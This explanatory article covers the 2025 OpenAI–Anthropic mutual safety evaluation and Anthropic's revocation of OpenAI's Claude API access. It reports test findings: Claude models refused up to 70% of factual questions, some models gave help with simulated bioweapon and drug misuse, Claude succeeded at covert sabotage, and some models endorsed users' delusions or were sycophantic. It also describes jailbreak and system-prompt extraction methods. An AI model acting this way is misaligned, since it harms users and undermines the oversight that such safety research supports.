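# OpenAI and Anthropic as rivals and safety partners: the 2025 joint evaluation and the Claude access dispute

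## How two competitors came to test each other's models, June to July 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic are competing American companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In June and July 2025, each company ran its in-house safety tests on models the other had already released, in what they called a pilot "evaluation exercise". On 29 July, before the results were published, Anthropic ended OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic promised to continue access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Both companies published their findings on 27 August.

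### Shared origins and the competition of 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI*, and became widely known through ChatGPT. Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Dario had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela its vice president of safety and policy.

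The usual explanation for the split is a disagreement about safety. The investment firm InterCapital writes that the founders cited differences over OpenAI's direction on it. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* adds a second motive, saying the group left to build a rival focused on safety and on selling to businesses. The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that Anthropic was both a critic of OpenAI and a competitor for its customers from the start. Staff continued to move between the companies. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" project on controlling very capable AI systems, joined Anthropic in May 2024.

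By the summer of 2025, competing in AI had become expensive. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Maxwell Zeff, TechCrunch, 2025) described $100 million pay packages for top researchers and billion-dollar bets on data centres as ordinary costs of taking part. Data centres house the chips on which a company trains and runs its models, so a lab short of computing power falls behind however good its researchers are. The two companies also competed for programmers as customers. Anthropic sold Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, and OpenAI had a competing product in Codex. OpenAI's own programmers apparently used Claude too. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, OpenAI's access to Claude was cut off over an allegation that they had used it "in the process of building new GPT models".

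The two companies' best models were also close in ability. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. The research group Epoch AI gives o3 a combined capability score of 147 and Claude Opus 4 a score of 143. On Aider Polyglot, a set of programming tasks, o3 scored 81% and Claude Opus 4 scored 72%.

Figures like these come from benchmarking, which means running the same tasks on several models to compare their performance. A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves harmfully, whether people can misuse it, or whether it acts against its developers' intentions. A model that programs brilliantly may still do badly on all of this. For both kinds of testing, the tester must be able to send a model many requests and collect the answers.

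### Why a lab needs its rival's API

That ability comes through an application programming interface (API), a paid service that lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its replies. The model stays on the developer's computers, and customers never receive its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. EA Crux Project, a reference site, calls this structured access and notes that it lets the developer set usage policies and monitor what customers do. It also means the developer can refuse a customer access.

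A lab that wants to test a competitor's closed model therefore depends on the competitor for access. Its staff could type questions into the public chatbot, but a serious safety test may involve thousands of prompts, and the tester often has to write the system prompt as well, which is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user arrives. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which combines interviews with AI researchers and a survey of published safety studies, concludes that insufficient access frequently limits such work. The access needed varies a good deal by research area. The paper considers repeated sampling from a model, among other forms of access, and recommends that developers build special "research APIs" for outsiders.

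Even a paying customer with full access to the ordinary API faces a further obstacle. Companies put filters and blocks around their commercial models, called model-external safeguards because they are separate from the behaviour trained into the model itself. If a filter stops a tester's request for help with a biological weapon, the tester learns about the filter but not how the model would have answered. To find that out, a lab needs its rival's help, even when the model has been on sale for months.

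### The arrangement

In early summer 2025, the companies agreed that each would evaluate the other's public models with its own tests, without first writing a common set. Anthropic gave as one reason that much of the work on alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model's conduct matches what its developers want, takes place inside companies that publish it late or never (quoted in Megan Crouse, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, eWeek, 2025). VentureBeat quoted a related argument from Anthropic that designing test scenarios involves so many free choices that one research team cannot explore them all. On this reasoning, an outsider's tests are useful because the outsider made different choices, and a jointly written test set would have lost some of that advantage.

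Both labs then relaxed some of the safeguards external to their models. In its report on the exercise, OpenAI (2025) said that these safeguards would have interfered with the tests, and that relaxing them is common practice when testing for dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI tested two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It left their reasoning mode on in most cases, so that the models worked through a problem in writing before answering, and ran some additional tests with the mode off. Its tests fell into four groups:

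- Instruction hierarchy, or whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's when they conflict. In one test OpenAI hid a password in the system prompt and then tried to coax it out of the model.
- Jailbreaking, or attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and put each to the model in roughly 20 disguises, such as a translation or a misleading extra instruction, which makes about 1,200 prompts.
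- Hallucination, the confident statement of things that are false.
- Scheming, in which a model pursues some aim deceptively.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that powered ChatGPT at the time. According to a summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, its methods relied more on long simulated situations. Automated agents built on Claude held thousands of conversations with the models in unusual settings. Researchers also built separate scenarios by hand in which a model had the chance to blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a person medical care. An investigator agent then examined each model in 50 open-ended inquiries of about 100 turns each. Finally, Anthropic used SHADE-Arena, which tests how well a model can carry out subtle sabotage.

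The companies ran parallel studies and published their separate reports on the same day. Anthropic described the exercise as "simultaneous alignment assessments" on its *Alignment Science Blog*. OpenAI advised reading the two reports together because neither covered all the models on all the tests.

### Public API or special access?

Accounts of how the labs accessed each other's models seem to conflict. According to Zeff, each lab gave its rival "special API access", and the versions of the models it opened up had fewer safeguards than usual. OpenAI wrote that it ran all its tests of Claude over "a public API", which, if correct, leaves it unclear what was special about its access.

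The two descriptions most likely concern the channel the testers used and the special treatment of their requests, respectively. A developer can loosen the filters on one customer's public API traffic without building that customer a separate channel. OpenAI mentions the relaxed safeguards and the public API in consecutive sentences and evidently saw no tension between them.

OpenAI's account suggests that the models kept their safety training, although Zeff's looser phrase about "versions" of the models could be read to mean that the labs had removed it. OpenAI refers to safeguards external to the model and describes its jailbreaking tests as tests of "trained-in safeguards". Those tests would have made no sense if Anthropic had removed Claude's safety training. Without the external filters, OpenAI could see how well that training worked by itself.

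OpenAI's statement covers only its own tests of Anthropic's models. Indirect evidence suggests that Anthropic also had something close to ordinary access to OpenAI's models, since it ran into two difficulties that an ordinary customer would have had. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic left out o3-pro, which OpenAI released on 10 June, because it was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports". Anthropic also noted that some of its tests relied on prefill, in which the tester writes the opening words of a model's reply and the model continues, and that OpenAI's API did not offer this to outside users.

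If OpenAI's safety testers reached Claude through the same public channel as its product engineers, the two groups' access differed only in which accounts and purposes Anthropic chose to allow. Zeff reported that Anthropic revoked the access of an OpenAI team other than the testers.

### What each lab gave up and what it kept

Each company let a competitor test its models with some safeguards turned off, choose the tests, and publish the results, including unflattering ones. Each also revealed what it tests for and how, because it ran its in-house tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI counted this as a benefit and said the exercise had given it a chance to re-examine some of its own evaluations. The tests seem to have required only modest effort. OpenAI found them mostly straightforward to run, although it thought more standard testing software would make a repeat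 easier.

Neither company handed over its model weights or submitted an unreleased model, which were worth more commercially than what they did share. GPT-5 was not included because OpenAI did not launch it until early August, after the tests had run. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had already moved ChatGPT to a newer system than the four Anthropic had examined. Because the exercise covered only released models, neither lab could use it to catch a fault in the other's model before the public had it.

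Outside testers have sometimes obtained more access. The British government's AI Security Institute later tested a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for a tendency to sabotage safety research. Access was uneven there too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that the testers had the full chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and published extracts from it.

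### Limits on comparison

OpenAI warned that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons" between the two companies' systems, because of differences in access and its much deeper familiarity with its own models. It also cautioned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions from the results. Both labs said they were studying propensities, meaning the harmful things a model might try to do when a situation invites them. The tests did not measure how often such situations arise in real use, so the rate of misbehavior in scenarios built to provoke it should not be read as the rate in ordinary conversations.

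The more specific problems came from using tests that each lab had developed around its own models. OpenAI dropped one group of instruction tests because the two companies structure developer messages differently. For another group, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that human testers had found to cause trouble for particular OpenAI models. This favours Claude, since nobody had searched for the prompts that would trouble Claude most. The automatic grader in the jailbreaking tests put Claude at a disadvantage. It tended to mark a response as a failure when a model declined by redirecting the conversation instead of refusing bluntly, and OpenAI's manual review found such errors more often for the two Claude models than for OpenAI's own.

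Anthropic's half of the evaluation had distortions too. Most of its tests presented tasks as plain text rather than in the way OpenAI recommended for its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the tests' output, and acknowledged that this could introduce bias. The known errors do not all favour the lab that ran the test, so a reader cannot correct for them simply by marking down that lab's models.

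## Anthropic ends OpenAI's general access to Claude, July to August 2025

On 29 July 2025, four weeks before the two companies published their test results, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude through the API. The technology magazine WIRED first reported this on 1 August, citing unnamed sources, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. Some later accounts misdate the cut-off to 1 August, the day of WIRED's story. OpenAI launched its next major model, GPT‑5, on 7 August, nine days after it lost access, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025).

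Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access to Claude models. Anthropic said that OpenAI's staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that this broke the contract.

### What each company said

Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that Claude Code had become the usual choice of programmers everywhere, so it was no surprise that OpenAI's technical staff were also using Anthropic's coding tools "ahead of the launch of GPT-5". He called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

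Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, replied that it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety". She said OpenAI respected the decision but found it "disappointing considering our API remains available to them".

According to WIRED's unnamed sources, as relayed by PYMNTS, OpenAI had connected Claude to its own internal tools through the API instead of using the chat window. This let it compare Claude with its own models at coding and creative writing. OpenAI also looked at how Claude responded to safety-related prompts on subjects including child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

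Nulty and Wong were talking about different activities, so their statements do not contradict each other. Nulty complained that programmers at OpenAI were using Claude Code, and his remark about coders everywhere suggests that he meant ordinary programming. Wong defended evaluating a rival's models. In the quoted remarks, she neither admitted nor denied that OpenAI's staff wrote code with Claude Code, and Nulty did not object to evaluation.

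Nulty's phrase "ahead of the launch" also gives the timing of OpenAI's use but not its purpose, which journalists described differently. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI's teams had used Claude Code for internal testing. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, wrote that they had used it to test GPT-5, and reported that OpenAI said it had not used the API to work on its own code. That would be a real denial, but it goes further than Wong's quoted statement. The Windows Report headline, *Microsoft rival Anthropic accuses OpenAI of misusing Claude to train GPT-5*, overstates Anthropic's case, since Nulty, as quoted, made no accusation about training.

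### The competing-product clauses

Nulty's charge rests on a restriction in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard contract for businesses that buy access to Claude. Customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes using them "to train competing AI models". They also may not resell the service, "reverse engineer or duplicate" it, or help anyone else do any of these things. The only exemption is for what Anthropic has "expressly approved".

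The wording seems unchanged since the dispute. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, captured the contract on 21 October 2026, and it was still dated 17 June 2025, six weeks before the cut-off. The clause as Crouse quoted it in August 2025 lacks the words about reselling but otherwise matches closely, so it was probably abridged.

The clause is broader than a ban on training with Claude's answers. It depends on the customer's purpose in using the service, and under a later section of the contract the word "including" is not limiting, so training a rival model is only one example of building a competing product. The contract does not define a competing product or mention benchmarking. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes a more explicit policy from Cohere for AI, which lists benchmarking among the commercial uses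 of a model's output that it forbids.

OpenAI had a matching rule. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, customers may not "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with OpenAI's products. They may, however, use output to build models that sort or classify data, provided they do not distribute or sell those models, and to customise OpenAI's own models through its services. OpenAI has since issued a version dated 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

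OpenAI's rule and Anthropic's have much the same effect on the conduct Nulty described, although OpenAI's looks narrower because it covers what customers do with the model's output, regardless of why they wanted access. Code written by a coding agent is output, so if Anthropic's programmers had used OpenAI's Codex to write the software that trains Claude, OpenAI could have made a very similar complaint. Wong pointed out that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API, but that was OpenAI's choice, and its contract would have allowed it to be stricter.

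All of this assumes, as press accounts do, that OpenAI bought Claude on the standard terms. A customer of OpenAI's size could have negotiated its own.

### How Anthropic could enforce the clause

Under its standard contract, Anthropic can either terminate the agreement with a customer who violates the restriction or suspend the customer's access. To terminate, it must give 30 days' notice, and the customer keeps the contract by fixing the breach within that time. Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer is violating the restriction. It owes no compensation for a suspension, but it must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and to restore the service once the customer has fixed the problem. The press reports of the cut-off mention no notice period, which suggests that Anthropic suspended access.

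A customer who disagrees must try to settle the matter informally for 45 days before going to arbitration. OpenAI gave no public sign of wanting to dispute the decision, and Wong's statement that the company respected it suggests that OpenAI did not want to.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that a court would uphold such a clause. They argue that AI companies probably hold no copyright in what their models produce, and that restrictions aimed at competitors have an even weaker legal basis than those aimed at harmful uses. When they wrote, in December 2024, no AI company had tried to enforce its terms of use by seeking damages or an injunction, though some had suspended accounts.

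Their doubts about the clause's legal force hardly affected the cut-off, because a company that runs an API can close an account without going to court. The doubts would have mattered if Anthropic had wanted to control the answers OpenAI had already collected. Closing the account would not retrieve those answers, and Anthropic might have had to rely on the clause to stop OpenAI from using them.

### A worked example

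Suppose an OpenAI engineer gives the same programming tasks to Claude and to an unreleased OpenAI model, then compares the results. Whether this breaks Anthropic's rule depends on what the comparison is for.

The engineer might publish the two scores. The clause does not plainly forbid this, since a published score is not a competing product and does not directly help anyone build one. OpenAI did something similar in autumn 2025 with *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), which compared the work of seven AI models with that of human professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, with expert graders judging 47.6% of its work to be at least as good as the human's. The researchers used Claude through its ordinary user interface to test a file-creation feature, so the study does not show whether OpenAI had API access at the time.

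Suppose instead that the engineer notices that most of the tasks only Claude solved involve databases, and recommends training the OpenAI model on more database problems. None of Claude's text goes into the new model, and it is unclear whether the clause applies. Anthropic could argue that the engineer still used Claude to improve a competing product, which the clause forbids. OpenAI could reply that developers run benchmarks largely to find their own models' weaknesses. If that counted as building a competing product, a rival could hardly benchmark Claude at all, yet Nulty himself described benchmarking as standard practice.

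OpenAI's reading seems more workable, but the contract does not settle the point. The same difficulty affects safety evaluation. A researcher who finds that Claude handles conversations about self-harm better than OpenAI's model will presumably want to improve OpenAI's model, which would make it both safer and more competitive with Claude.

The engineer's third option is to use Claude's 150 correct solutions as training data. This is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. The clause plainly forbids it when the new model competes with Claude. Anthropic's customer help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists using outputs as "training targets" among the prohibited uses. It allows customers to train specialised tools that do not compete with Claude, such as one that sorts documents by subject.

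No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained a model on Claude's answers. According to other outlets, WIRED's sources described comparisons between models. Such comparisons produce a collection of Claude's answers, so OpenAI may well have had suitable training material, but that does not prove OpenAI trained on it. Anthropic also appears not to have said publicly how many OpenAI employees used Claude Code, what they used it for, or how Anthropic found out.

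Nulty complained that OpenAI staff were using Claude Code, which differs from all three of these uses. If an engineer asks Claude Code to fix a fault in the software that trains GPT-5, Claude is helping fairly directly to build a competing product, even though its answers never become training data. It is hard to see a violation in using it to tidy up the company's payroll system. An outsider cannot judge how strong Anthropic's case was without knowing which kind of work the staff were doing.

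### The exception for benchmarking and safety evaluation

Nulty said Anthropic would "continue to ensure OpenAI has API access" for benchmarking and safety evaluations, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI’s access to Claude*. He too called this standard practice across the industry, so both companies publicly agreed that rivals should be able to test each other's models.

Reports differed on what the promise meant. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify for this kind of access. But Tom's Guide quoted Nulty mentioning OpenAI by name, which makes it fairly clear that Anthropic meant to include it. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic cuts OpenAI’s Claude API access over alleged terms-of-service breach* (2025) reported that Anthropic would restore limited access but had not explained how the restriction would work. "Restore" implies that OpenAI's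 testers lost access for a time, whereas Nulty's "continue" implies that they did not.

In the worked example, Anthropic would receive the same 200 programming tasks whether the engineer meant to publish a score or to plan the next round of training. Anthropic can monitor what a customer sends to Claude, but not what the customer does with the results. To enforce a distinction between the two uses, it would have to approve particular accounts or teams and largely trust what OpenAI said they were doing.

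The exception is also missing from the contract. Anthropic's terms provide only for uses that it has expressly approved, and an amendment agreed with a customer takes effect only if both sides sign it. A spokesperson's remark to a journalist is not a signed amendment, though it might count as approval. Unless the companies had a private agreement, OpenAI's safety testers could use Claude only as long as Anthropic chose to allow it.

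Nulty's promise, as quoted, covered only API access. The joint evaluation had also required both companies to relax some of their model-external safeguards.

Neither company appears to have said publicly whether OpenAI ever regained general access.

### The Windsurf precedent

Anthropic had already restricted Windsurf's access to Claude that summer because of a connection with OpenAI. Windsurf made a programming tool that let users choose between models from several developers, including Anthropic. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May, it gave several of Windsurf's competitors direct access on the first day but left Windsurf out, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025).

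In early June, Anthropic also withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf said it had received less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). It could buy some capacity from other suppliers, but not enough to meet demand, and it stopped offering the models directly to users on its free and trial plans. Users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts to Windsurf, which Techzine describes as more expensive and more complicated. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, said the company had been willing to pay for the full capacity.

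Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, confirmed that the takeover reports were the main reason. He said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to favour customers who would stay with it. OpenAI had not confirmed the purchase, and it never went through. Windsurf's leaders joined Google, and the rest of the company merged with Cognition, another maker of coding software.

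Kaplan's remark is puzzling because Anthropic was already supplying Claude to OpenAI, or was about to. OpenAI ran its half of the joint evaluation over the public API in June and July. Perhaps he was thinking of Claude as a component in an OpenAI product and did not count access for testing as a sale. If so, Anthropic made the same distinction in June that Nulty made eight weeks later, between letting a rival examine Claude and letting it profit from Claude's work.

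Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule, as it did OpenAI. It was evidently prepared to withdraw Claude for commercial reasons alone, so the alleged breach may not have been its only motive in July. The Decoder suggested that competition over programming was driving Anthropic's decisions, since GPT-5 was expected to challenge Claude Code's lead. Computing power may again have played a part. According to Notebookcheck, Anthropic had tightened the limits on Claude Code for all customers a day before the cut-off, citing rapid growth and violations of its terms.

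The cut-off probably came too late to have much effect on GPT-5. Tom's Guide pointed out at the time that OpenAI had probably finished its early comparisons with rival models, and GPT-5 launched within days. The cut-off could have more effect on OpenAI's later models and on the daily work of any OpenAI programmers who relied on Claude Code.

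## The joint publication of 27 August 2025 and what each side said

On 27 August 2025, four weeks after the cut-off, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a report on the other's models. OpenAI called the work a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation" and thanked the Anthropic researchers who took part. OpenAI did not mention in its introduction or its account of the lessons learned that it had since lost most of its access to Claude. The companies' staff addressed the dispute in press interviews.

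### The stated reasons for cooperating

Like Anthropic, OpenAI valued a rival's tests because they could reveal what its own had missed. It cited Anthropic's tests on "Spirituality & Gratitude" and "Bizarre Behavior", which lay outside OpenAI's usual priorities, and said they helped confirm that its models behaved well in less conventional settings.

OpenAI also wrote that AI labs must "continue to hold each other accountable" and raise the standard of safety testing. "Accountable" is a strong word for this arrangement. A lab can put pressure on a competitor by publishing an embarrassing result, but neither company described any obligation to fix the problems the other found.

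According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic wanted to help alignment evaluation mature and to "establish production-ready best practices", which presumably means methods dependable enough to use on commercial models. Anthropic also stressed releasing testing materials publicly, according to the summary of its report, so that researchers with access to the models could assess them without first arranging a partnership between developers.

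The two labs differed in what they said they had learned. Anthropic said OpenAI's findings had helped it identify some limitations of its own models, according to Hi-Network's *OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each others' models* (2025). OpenAI mostly reported confirmation, writing that the weaknesses Anthropic found "generally align with our own active research priorities". Its list of lessons includes no flaw it first learned of from Anthropic. That is a modest result for an exercise meant to find what a lab's own tests miss, although OpenAI may have preferred not to publicize any surprises.

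### Zaremba and Carlini on working with a rival

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba gave the fullest explanation of the company's position in an interview with Zeff of TechCrunch. He said collaboration between labs had become more important because AI had reached a "consequential" stage, with millions of people using it every day. *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (Gülen, 2025) quotes him asking how the industry could set a standard for safety and collaboration despite the billions of dollars invested and "the war for talent, users, and the best products".

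Zaremba's reasoning seems to be that a model's faults matter more as more people depend on it. But wide use also makes it more profitable to get ahead of rivals. Gülen notes that some experts feared competition over products would lead companies to compromise on safety. A lab that spends an extra month on testing gives its rivals that time to get ahead. Zaremba raised the question of how to set standards, but in the remarks that outlets reported, he did not say what would keep a lab to a common standard once following it hurt its business.

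The day before the reports came out, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave their son advice that contributed to his death. Speaking about the case, Zaremba said it would be a sad story if AI solved PhD-level problems while people suffered mental health problems from using it, and called this "a dystopian future that I'm not excited about". The case raised the problem of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users even when this harms them. Anthropic's half of the joint research studied sycophancy directly, although Gülen mistakenly wrote that the research had not.

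Zaremba said OpenAI's loss of access to Claude was unrelated to the joint evaluation. He expected the companies to keep competing fiercely even as their safety teams looked for ways to work together.

Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, took a similar position. He wanted to keep Claude open to OpenAI's safety researchers and to increase collaboration "wherever it's possible across the safety frontier", according to TechBriefly (2025). His position matched the promise Anthropic's spokesman had made at the time of the cut-off. Both men hoped to cover more subjects, test future models and see other labs do the same, but the outlets that carried Carlini's remarks reported no date or agreement for a second round.

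These accounts appear to draw on the same TechCrunch reporting, so they do not confirm one another. iAfrica also quotes Zaremba as saying that safety is an area where "competition shouldn't prevent collaboration". The quote is consistent with his other remarks, but it is missing from the other accounts and may not be authentic.

Zaremba now works on preparing society for powerful AI at the philanthropic OpenAI Foundation. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) describes him making the case for a $25 billion commitment to "AI resilience". He has also continued to side publicly with people at rival labs, and in July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive,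 Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signing a statement is a much smaller step for a company than opening its models to a competitor, but it fits the view Zaremba had expressed a year earlier.

### Whether rivalry coloured the reports

Anthropic's researchers judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, and they had concerns about misuse and sycophancy with every model except o3. They also reported that Opus 4 was among the models most likely to end up endorsing a simulated user's delusions. Anthropic's decision to publish these results suggests that it was not using the exercise to advertise Claude.

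OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, including drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Press accounts differ on o4-mini. Engadget grouped it with o3 as broadly in line with Anthropic's own models, while VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as writing that o4-mini and the two GPT models "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model". VentureBeat's account is probably more reliable on this point because it quotes Anthropic directly.

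OpenAI also published results that favoured its rival. The Claude models were best at following a developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them, slightly ahead of o3. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly in the password test.

Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI attributed most of the gap in the main jailbreaking test to errors by its automatic grader. In another test, the models had to act as mathematics tutors and resist requests to give away the answer. OpenAI's models accept a separate message from the developer, and using it raised o3's score above 0.98. OpenAI left that message out of the main comparison because Claude has no equivalent.

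Judgments of the hallucination results depended more on each lab's preferences. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models did, but it also hallucinated more. OpenAI wrote that the refusals limited Claude's usefulness and recommended giving the problem specific attention, though Anthropic could have described the same figures as sensible caution.

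An example shows why both descriptions are possible. Suppose two models each get half of their answers right, but one attempts 30 questions out of 100 and the other attempts 90. The cautious model gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and the bolder model gives 45 of each. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. OpenAI found something like this in a test of short factual questions, where o3 and the Claude models had roughly equal ratios of right to wrong answers. It ran the test without web browsing, which would have made the questions almost trivial. Zaremba, of OpenAI, suggested a fairly generous compromise in which OpenAI's models would refuse more often and Anthropic's would attempt more answers.

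OpenAI's commercial interest is most visible in what it wrote about GPT-5. It mentioned the model at least seven times, starting in the opening paragraph, and credited it with improvements in sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse. Anthropic had not tested GPT-5 in the exercise, so these claims were based on OpenAI's own work.

OpenAI also drew a general lesson that favors GPT-5 but that the results only partly support. It wrote that reasoning models tended to perform best across the evaluations, and it presented GPT-5 as bringing their benefits to all users. The jailbreaking results support this fairly well. But OpenAI's own scheming tests showed no consistent advantage for reasoning models, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did best in the test about real people. In Anthropic's tests, o4-mini, a reasoning model, was among the most willing to assist misuse.

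Anthropic also interpreted some results in its own favour. The Claude models succeeded at subtle sabotage more often than OpenAI's, and Anthropic attributed this mainly to their greater general skill at carrying out tasks. The explanation is reasonable, because a more capable agent will complete more tasks of any kind, including harmful ones, but it also presents a poor safety result as a sign of ability. According to Hi-Network, Anthropic, like OpenAI, said that newer versions of its models had already fixed some of the faults its rival found.

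The unflattering findings are some, but not strong, evidence of good faith. Each lab chose its own tests, and an outsider cannot tell whether either left one out because the results were inconvenient. Building tests around one's own models also biased OpenAI's scheming evaluation, which ran 13 scenarios 100 times each per model. OpenAI had developed almost all of the scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, yet it found almost no difference between the two companies' models. One could argue that a tie on tests aimed at OpenAI's weaknesses means Claude would do worse than OpenAI's models on neutral tests, though OpenAI did not argue this.

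The companies also risked fairly little by being candid, because the exercise covered only released models. Other researchers with paid access could have found many of the same faults, and by late August OpenAI could answer criticism of GPT-4o by pointing to GPT-5. A damaging report on a model weeks from launch would have been a harder test of each company's honesty. Each lab had evidently seen the other's findings before publication, since it commented on them in its own report. This gave them a chance to correct mistakes, and perhaps to ask for gentler wording.

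The reports could also have a bias that favours both companies. Gartner analyst Chirag Dekate described them to ZDNET as "a sophisticated attempt to frame the safety debate on the industry's own terms". On this view, the labs admit to serious flaws to show that they understand the problem best and should lead the response. This would explain the self-criticism about as well as good faith does. The labs could have had both motives, and the reports alone do not show how much each contributed.

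### Whether the cut-off and the exercise were connected

Zaremba's statement that the two events were unrelated is plausible. According to Gülen, the OpenAI team that lost access was separate from the one involved in the research. When Anthropic explained the cut-off, it made an exception for safety evaluation, and both companies still published on the same day four weeks later. If either company had wanted to retaliate, Anthropic for OpenAI's findings about Claude or OpenAI for the cut-off, abandoning the joint publication would have been an obvious step.

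Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) differs in saying that Anthropic revoked the special access it had granted for the tests. That would link the tests and the cut-off more closely, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise to preserve access for safety work, or with Carlini's wish to keep that access going. Techzine may have confused the cut-off with the end of the temporary testing arrangement. Gülen's account fits the other evidence better.

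Zaremba worked for OpenAI, which had lost access, and the decision was Anthropic's. He could give OpenAI's view but had no obvious way of knowing Anthropic's motives, and on the day of a joint publication he had reason to play down a quarrel. On the other hand, OpenAI had been willing to call the cut-off disappointing, and accusing Anthropic of punishing it for safety research would have been a much more damaging complaint. Techzine reports that both companies denied a connection, whereas Gülen and TechBriefly attribute the denial only to Zaremba.

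The timing would also fit a looser connection between the evaluation and the dispute. Anthropic may have waited to act until OpenAI had finished its tests so that the dispute would not disrupt them. Or working with OpenAI may have led Anthropic to look more closely at how OpenAI's other staff were using Claude. No public evidence supports either possibility, but outsiders cannot rule them out without knowing when Anthropic first noticed the use of Claude Code, which accounts it closed and who made the decision.

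The joint exercise and OpenAI's in-house comparisons with Claude before the cut-off overlapped more than the word "unrelated" suggests, because both covered safety. According to *Anthropic revokes OpenAI access to Claude*, the in-house results helped OpenAI compare its own models' behaviour and "make adjustments as needed". OpenAI could have used what it learned from the joint exercise in the same way. Zaremba's claim is therefore most convincing if he meant that Anthropic neither cut off OpenAI because of the exercise nor abandoned the exercise because of the alleged breach.

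## Attempts to renew mutual testing in 2026

Zaremba and Carlini had both hoped for further rounds of testing between their companies. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated over another round through their lawyers but gave it up. The companies quarrelled in public that year, though they also worked together more closely than before on some matters.

### Quarrels and common interests

The worst quarrel concerned military work. Anthropic had asked that its AI not decide autonomously to kill. According to Techdirt, a technology blog sharply critical of the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to destroy the company for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff in early March that operational decisions about military use were up to the government. Employees might approve of one strike and disapprove of another, he said, but "you don't get to weigh in on that". A memo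 about OpenAI by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leaked in early 2026.

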